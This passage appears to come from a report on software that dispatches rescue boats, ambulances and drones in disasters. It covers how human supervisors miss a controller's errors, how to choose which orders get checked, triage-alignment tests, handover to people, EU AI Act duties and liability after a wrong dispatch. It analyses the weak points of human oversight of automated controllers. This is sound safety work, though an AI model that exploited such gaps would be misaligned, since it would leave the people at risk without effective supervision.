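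The evidence that human approval helped is weaker than it looks, because the version with approval also had clearer maps on players' phones and a better planner, which allowed for the chance that players would refuse. In pilot tests without approval, players rejected the old planner's assignments eight times and never rejected the better planner's. Approval may have reduced wasted orders and arguments, but the share of targets rescued barely changed, from 23 of 32 with direct orders to 28 of 40 with approval.

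People at headquarters could make plans worse, too. In one session with approval, a headquarters player called the planner's first proposals stupid and replaced three of the four with targets close to the cloud. Two responders "died" in the game, and the team completed only one of the three replacement tasks. The software had the information to warn the player of the danger but did not do so.

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn et al., 2015), 40 people allocated drones in a laboratory, either by hand or with a planner whose proposals they could change. The planner lowered their workload and helped them replan better. This fits the view that automated planners are faster than people but can be brittle when something unexpected happens, which Cummings, How and colleagues put forward in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration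 in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. But people have to notice the unexpected event, and some participants in the laboratory study relied too heavily on the planner.

### Why people approve bad orders

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A supervisor can make a commission error, approving a bad order even though other information contradicts it, or an omission error, overlooking a problem because the software has not pointed it out. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments less well than people without one.

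A supervisor can get into the habit of approving orders without checking them, and without being lazy. If 95% of a controller's orders are good, approving all of them is right 19 times out of 20 and much faster than checking each one. The rare bad outcome may come an hour later, when nobody connects it with the approval.

Copenhagen's dispatchers had the opposite problem for a similar reason. When most alerts are false, ignoring one is usually right. Telling staff to trust the software more, or to trust it less, therefore can't fix both problems. Staff need to know when the software tends to be wrong. For example, it might handle single-vehicle calls well but underestimate journey times on flooded roads.

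Approval is particularly weak against omissions, because if the controller loses a call, there is no order for the supervisor to reject. The supervisor therefore needs a separate list of everyone still waiting, with the longest waits at the top so that older incidents don't scroll out of sight, as they did in London's ambulance dispatch system in 1992.

Like the software monitors described earlier, a supervisor who relies on the same outdated map as the controller will miss the same mistakes. Checking a second source, such as by calling a nearby crew, helps more than having another person look at the same map.

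A service can measure how well its supervisors check. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of fake weapons among the X-ray images of real bags. A dispatch centre could insert a few bad orders, which the software would never send to crews, and count how many the supervisor rejects. A supervisor who catches 12 of 20 test orders each week would know within a month that the safeguard misses about two in five. The tests take time away from real calls, so they belong in quiet periods, though supervisors may be more alert then than during a flood.

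### Choosing what a person checks

With 300 orders an hour, the supervisor has to skip most of them, and the service can decide in advance which ones. Suppose 15 of the 300 are wrong and the supervisor recognises two thirds of the wrong orders they check. If they check 80 at random, four will be wrong on average, and they will catch two or three of those.

Suppose the controller holds back only orders that are hard to undo or unlike its usual ones, such as sending the last boat out of a district, moving a crew into fast water, or using a road that no vehicle has driven since the flood began. If this rule selects 24 orders, including nine of the wrong ones, the supervisor catches six of them. The checks take 18 minutes of the hour, which leaves time to look at the list of waiting callers or spend longer on a difficult case.

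The other six wrong orders go out unchecked, so the rule works only if most of them are easy to correct. The rule also relies on the software to detect unusual orders, so it will miss wrong orders that look ordinary, such as one that sends the second-nearest ambulance because the nearest one's status is out of date.

Commanders can do much of their oversight before the flood by setting limits, such as how far a boat may travel from its district or how many crews the controller may move within ten minutes. A limit applies to all 300 orders, including those issued at four in the morning. But commanders can't foresee every situation, so someone on duty needs the authority to lift a limit, and the software should show how many orders each limit is blocking. If a limit that normally blocks two orders an hour suddenly blocks 40, either the controller is failing or the limit no longer suits the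 flood.

Reviewing orders afterwards finds recurring mistakes. If 5% of orders are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one wrong order. If an error affects 1% of orders, reviewers need a sample of about 300 for a similar chance. They should also examine supervisors' overrides, since some will have made things worse. Review comes too late for patients who have already waited, but it can help later patients if someone has the authority to change the software or the limits within days.

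In writing about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" means oversight that amounts to more than pressing a button. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that it requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. By that test, a supervisor who clicks "approve" 300 times an hour may have less control than a commander who set good limits the evening before and knows how the controller behaves within them.

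### Delegating triage on purpose

In the Moment, a programme that DARPA launched in 2022, studies what would make people willing to let software decide without them. It deals with triage on the battlefield and after mass-casualty events, where experienced medics may disagree and no answer is clearly right. Researchers measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of particular human decision-makers, then test whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm that decides as they would.

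*DecisionFlow* (2025) describes a related test for language models in military triage. The test covers six attributes, including how strictly the model follows protocol, how fair it is, how much risk it avoids and whether it keeps caring for current patients. Each attribute has a high and a low setting, making 12 targets. A model does well if its choices match the target.

This would be useful to a city that has agreed on its priorities and wants software that keeps to them. But "low fairness" is also one of the targets, so a good score shows that a model follows the priorities it is given, even unfair ones. A person's willingness to delegate to software is also weak evidence that the software is safe. A medic may willingly hand decisions to software that shares the medic's blind spots, and judging as the medic would doesn't help if the software has the wrong number of casualties.

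### What the supervisor has to see

A useful approval screen shows what an order takes from other sites as well as what it achieves. For the care home in the earlier flood example, it might read: "Move boat 2 from Mill Lane to the care home. Mill Lane then waits 50 minutes. Gauge reading 8 minutes old. Decide by 2.10." It should also offer the next-best plan, because a supervisor whose only alternative is to reject the order may approve a poor one rather than send no help.

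NAMUR, the research project behind the drone system that Merritt and colleagues describe, is built around such a preview. One language-model agent splits a spoken or typed request into smaller tasks. A second locates places such as "the eastern tree line" on the map, and a third chooses the drones and proposes their movements, which the operator must confirm. Another agent then stores a summary of what happened, which helps the system understand later requests such as "now move it to the nearest safe landing zone".

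The preview lets an operator catch a misunderstanding before the drone acts on it, but reviewing every movement becomes impractical with many drones. Ten drones that each need a new movement every two minutes would produce 300 previews an hour. The operator would have to approve whole search patterns instead, and would then see less of each movement. The stored summary also needs checking against the flight log, because a mistake in it could affect how the system interprets the next request.

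Merritt and colleagues warn that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term but cause "attention tunneling", in which the operator concentrates on the alert and loses track of the overall situation. They have worked with Danish and Spanish emergency services on these designs, but theirs is a position paper with no trial results. They want future tests to measure whether alerts have this effect.

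In an early *FleetScape* prototype, the display automatically turned, zoomed in on and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. Pilots could take control faster, but they complained that they lost sight of the rest of the mission. Xu and colleagues replaced this view with a gentler zoom and kept a small overview map on the side. Some pilots also wanted to supervise drones in groups, one per building, which would give them fewer things to watch.

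Supervisors also need to know when the basis for an earlier decision has changed. HAC-ER records which reports, pictures and people each plan depends on. In one example from Ramchurn et al., a drone operator mislabeled a water source as damaged infrastructure, and a commander approved a team to go there. When someone corrected the label, the software traced every plan that relied on it and notified the commander. In tests, such warnings arrived in less than a minute. The warnings save supervisors from rechecking old decisions, but they work only if someone finds the error and enters the correction.

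### When the person has to take over

If the controller fails while issuing 300 orders an hour, its supervisor can't do the same job by hand, because at three minutes per incident, the figure used earlier for a dispatcher, the work would take at least 15 people. A realistic handover reduces the work first. Crews finish the tasks they already have, the software prints or displays the waiting list in order of urgency, and dispatchers assign only the most urgent cases until more staff arrive.

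A controller is also most likely to give up control when the situation is most confusing. Someone who has been watching for alerts may know little about the other boats and needs a few minutes to catch up. Another danger is mode error, in which a person misunderstands what the automation is doing. For example, a dispatcher might think the controller is still covering the eastern district when it has stopped. *FleetScape* reduces this risk by showing each drone's mode the same way on every display and letting a pilot fly only one drone by hand at a time. The others continue on their own or hold their position.

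Handing back one district at a time would do the same for rescue boats. The controller could keep working in the west, where its data are good, while a dispatcher runs the flooded centre. The boundary has to be clear, or the controller and the dispatcher may both send the same boat.

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation" described the longer-term problem. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases it can't handle, but people learn to handle hard cases by doing routine work. A dispatcher who has approved a controller's proposals for three years may no longer know which roads flood first or how long it takes to carry someone down from a third floor, and new staff may never have learned these things.

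The obvious remedy is for staff to practise allocating by hand regularly. If allocating by hand makes each patient wait 20 seconds longer, doing it on one shift in ten adds two seconds to the average wait, which seems acceptable. Services will be tempted to choose quiet shifts, when the practice does least harm. Staff would then practise allocating only when it is easy, so the unannounced exercises described earlier should include far more calls than staff can answer.

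## What does the law require, and who answers for a bad allocation?

The European Union has the most detailed law on AI that dispatches emergency services, but its main duties don't apply yet. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to its use, and Annex III lists the uses it treats as high-risk. Point 5(d) of the annex, reproduced by Springlex, covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets the order in which they are sent, or triages emergency patients. These systems are legal, but their suppliers and users must meet extra requirements.

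These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Controllers already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A design counts as "on the market" once one unit is installed. A supplier that installs a controller in one town in November 2027 can therefore sell the same design to other towns until August 2030 without meeting the requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but a fire service could lawfully use an older controller for two years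 after that.

The Act also covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and a recital excludes programs that just carry out rules written by people. London's 1992 dispatch system used a fixed rule to find the nearest ambulance, so it might not have counted as AI under the Act.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for emergency services:

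| What the software does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Forecasts floods or models how wildfires might spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Covered but exempt |
| Interprets weather risks beforehand to help people decide where to place crews | Covered but exempt |
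| Listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call taker | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and clearly recommends where staff should go | High-risk |

The last example shows that a controller can be high-risk even in advice mode. The Commission says human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by adding an "approve" button. But human involvement can help show that a system does only narrow or preparatory work, which is the basis for the two exemptions in the table. The software in the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial closely resembles the fifth example.

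The fourth and sixth examples are hard to separate. "High fire risk in the north tomorrow" looks like preparatory information, while "move two engines north" is a recommendation. A supplier that wants the exemption has a reason to keep its output vague, even if the clearer version would help a tired commander more.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

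### A damage map that everyone follows

A map that only labels buildings as damaged or intact is probably exempt or outside point 5(d), even if commanders always follow it. The classification depends mainly on the supplier's intended purpose, and much less on how people use the map. It would likely change if the map ranked buildings in the order crews should search them.

The map's legal status also changes if an agency connects it to a program that sends ambulances. The Commission would assess the two together as one high-risk system, and the map would lose any exemption. An agency that makes the connection itself may take on the supplier's legal duties. Under the Omnibus, the map's original supplier then has to disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably include that prohibition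 in their terms.

A drone fleet that assigns itself to fires would probably be high-risk too, because it dispatches a firefighting service. But AI that keeps the drones from crashing comes mainly under aviation law, which has to take the Act's requirements into account. The software that prevents collisions could therefore run on the same computer as the software that assigns drones to fires, but under different rules. Scout drones are harder to classify. A drone that only takes pictures may fall outside point 5(d), unless a system uses those pictures to dispatch crews automatically.

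### What the supplier must build

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the requirements for high-risk systems. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them by design where possible, and test the system against thresholds it sets beforehand. For example, the supplier might require that 99% of orders use boat positions less than 90 seconds old.

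The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and systems that are as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The supplier of a dispatch system checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved. A weak threshold could therefore go unnoticed until an authority inspects the system or something goes wrong.

The rules on instructions may help agencies more, because they require the supplier to state the accuracy it has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. For flood software, a failed phone mast is foreseeable. Agencies would get some of the performance information that emergency managers told RAND they lacked.

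Suppliers must also check their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, crews find more flooded homes wherever the controller sends more crews.

For human oversight, the Act requires the supplier to enable people to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. For a rescue fleet, that state has to be a working fallback rather than a halt. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each order, and its rule that two people must confirm a result applies only to certain biometric identification. It therefore allows automatic dispatch if the oversight suits the risk, although the evidence on supervisors gives reason to doubt how many errors they will catch.

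### What the agency must do

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists the duties of the organisation using the system. The organisation must choose supervisors with the competence, training and authority to intervene, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. Employers must tell crews about the system before they start working under it. A public agency may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

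If the agency has reason to think the controller poses a risk to people's health or safety, it must suspend the controller and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The suspension might come in the middle of a flood, which is another reason to keep enough trained staff to allocate boats by hand.

Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires them to describe which groups are likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The Omnibus lets them refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

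For a town with a remote valley, a good assessment would show how many rescues each district might lose under each set of weights. But a town could complete the form without showing this, because Article 27 doesn't say which priorities are acceptable. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that national authorities may examine systems more strictly.

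### Starting before the checks are finished

If a new high-risk system becomes available just as a flood begins, the market surveillance authority can allow it into use for a limited time while the supplier completes the formal compliance check, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*. The supplier or agency must justify the request with an exceptional reason, such as protecting life and health. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130* explains that the exception exists because quick access to new technology can be crucial for health and safety.

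A civil protection authority can start using the system without permission if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. It must apply for permission during or after the use, without undue delay.

Under Article 46, the regulator can grant this exception only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on risk management, logs, oversight and robustness. The exception therefore postpones the formal procedure but doesn't allow an agency to use a controller that fails those requirements.

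If the regulator refuses, the agency must stop using the system at once and discard all its results and outputs. This makes sense for a stored list of suspects, but a rescue controller's outputs may include orders that six boats are already carrying out. Dispatchers would have to take over those assignments without leaving anyone stranded. Deleting the orders would also destroy evidence if someone had died, so the agency should ask the regulator whether it can keep a sealed copy for investigators.

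### The United States and Britain

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training and human oversight.

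An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. This waiver goes further than Article 46 because it can remove a safeguard itself, not just the procedure for checking it.

The memorandum binds the US Wildland Fire Service but not a county fire authority such as Orange County's. Counties, cities and states run most American dispatch, so the rules for an allocation system depend on state law, local policy and the terms of the agency's contract. Two neighbouring counties could therefore use the same controller with very different safeguards.

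Britain has no equivalent of Annex III. Its most relevant rule is in data protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised. If software uses personal data to make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, that person must be able to learn about the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. The law is stricter if the decision uses health data, as many rescue decisions would.

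Under the British rule, human involvement can change which duties apply, so a court might have to decide whether a supervisor who has 12 seconds for each order is meaningfully involved. The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone waiting on a roof for rescue, though it could help a family find out afterwards what happened.

### A boat sent the wrong way

Suppose boat 2 is four minutes from Mill Lane, where a man's oxygen supply is running out. The controller proposes sending the boat to the care home instead, because a data company's live flood map shows deep water there. The map froze two hours ago on a forecast the company has since corrected, and the home is dry. The controller doesn't check how old the map is. The commander, who has 300 orders an hour to review, approves the move after 12 seconds. The boat reaches Mill Lane 50 minutes late, and the man has died.

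The man's family couldn't claim damages under the AI Act. It lets regulators impose fines, and entitles people to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. The family would have to claim damages under other laws, which differ widely between countries.

Courts are often reluctant to hold emergency services liable for failing to rescue someone. In a 1997 English case about canoeists lost in Lyme Bay, a judge rejected a claim that the coastguard was liable for misdirecting the search. But in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after a woman with asthma waited about 40 minutes for an ambulance that staff had said was coming. The court stressed that an ambulance had been available and that there was no conflict over priorities. In the Mill Lane case, it would therefore matter a great deal whether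 a dispatcher had told the man to stay where he was because a boat was coming.

Many American states have a similar rule, under which a local agency owes its duty to the public as a whole unless it has created a special relationship with one person, for example by promising help. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), New York's highest court upheld damages after a 911 operator promised a woman help and police went to the wrong address. State emergency laws often add immunity during a declared disaster, except for serious misconduct.

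The US federal government is generally immune from liability for decisions that involve policy judgment, but not if its staff broke a specific mandatory rule. A controller involves both policy and technical decisions. How much weight a council gives to a remote valley is a policy choice, while accepting a map that has stopped updating looks much more like a technical mistake. An agency that makes "never use a map older than 20 minutes" mandatory could therefore weaken its immunity if it then breaks the rule, but that would be a poor reason not to have the rule.

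When a commander makes a mistake, the employer normally pays any damages, and American law often protects emergency workers from personal liability unless they were grossly negligent. Criminal charges are possible but rare. David Duckenfield, the police commander at the 1989 Hillsborough football stadium disaster, stood trial for gross negligence manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

A commander may still get most of the public blame, because theirs is the only name on the order. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control takes the blame for an automated system's failure. This commander had little chance of finding the mistake, with 12 seconds to decide and a screen that didn't show how old the map was. The agency seems more responsible, because it assigned one person to decide on 300 orders an hour.

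**The supplier.** A new EU product liability directive expressly covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. The family would have to prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the supplier was careless. A court could order the supplier to disclose evidence. It could presume a defect if the supplier refused, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help the family's claim.

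The supplier would probably argue that the man died because his oxygen ran out, and that its software merely failed to bring help. It isn't clear how courts will treat that argument. U.S. courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The agency might separately sue the supplier under their contract, though software contracts often limit how much a supplier has to pay.

**The data provider.** The EU directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a damage map downloaded once would probably fall outside it. It does cover digital services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A live flood map built into the controller looks similar. But if the agency connected the map without the supplier's agreement, the supplier could argue that the map was outside its control. If a volunteer group had provided the map for free, there might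 be nobody to sue for the data error.

### When the chance was below one half

Even a clear mistake may not lead to compensation. In English negligence law, the family generally has to show that the man would probably have survived if the boat had arrived on time. If he had a 60% chance of surviving with a timely rescue, the claim could succeed, but with a 40% chance it would normally fail, even if the delay reduced that chance to zero.

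In ten such cases, about four people would die because of the delay, but none of the families would win. Lawsuits would also miss most of the harm from a controller that makes thousands of small errors, each slightly reducing someone's chance of survival. Regulators and agencies therefore have to look for that harm by examining the records of many decisions together.

### Has anyone ruled on this?

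No court or public inquiry seems to have decided who was responsible for an AI system's allocation of rescuers in a disaster. The closest cases involve human decisions or older software, such as London's 1992 dispatch program and the call-handling system that a coroner criticised after a death in 2017.

An inquiry can examine staffing, procurement and training as well as the final order, so it suits failures with several causes. The Manchester Arena Inquiry, for example, looked at how emergency services had responded to a 2017 bombing, and concluded in 2022 that one victim would probably have survived if not for failures in the response. But British public inquiries can't rule on civil or criminal liability, so a family may need a separate court case to get damages.

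### Replaying the decision

To find out why boat 2 turned round, investigators need the information that the controller had at that moment, including data that later turned out to be wrong. The agency should keep:

- the software version, priority weights and safety limits in force
- every input, with the time someone measured it and the time it reached the controller
- the options that the controller considered, their scores, and the list of people still waiting
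- what the commander's screen showed, what the commander did, and when
- when the crew received and acknowledged the order, and where the boat went

If the controller uses a random search method, such as Monte Carlo tree search, the agency also has to save the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Otherwise, running the same software again might produce a different order.

With these records, investigators can replay the decision and change one thing at a time. If they replace the frozen map with the corrected one and the boat continues to Mill Lane, the data error made a difference. If they put the frozen map back but add a check on the map's age, and the boat still goes to Mill Lane, the missing check made a difference too. If the boat turns round in every replay, the cause lies somewhere else, perhaps in the priorities the council chose. A replay can't show whether the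 commander would have approved a different order, or whether the man would have lived.

Storing a record of every order is not difficult. At 300 orders an hour, a 72-hour flood produces 21,600 records, which would take up about 22 gigabytes at one megabyte each. The agency should continuously copy the records to another site in case the flood destroys the server, and should make any later changes to them detectable.

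The AI Act requires less than this. For remote biometric identification, it lists what a log must contain, including who checked the result. For dispatch systems, it requires logs only of events relevant to finding risks and monitoring the system, so a supplier might comply without saving the rejected options or what the commander's screen showed. To get these records, an agency would have to require them in its contract.

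The agency has to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. That is too short for many investigations. For example, the Hillsborough commander's trial ended 30 years after the disaster. But the logs contain addresses and medical details, so the agency can't keep everything forever. It could delete routine logs after a few years and keep those from any disaster in which someone died until all inquests, inquiries and claims have ended.
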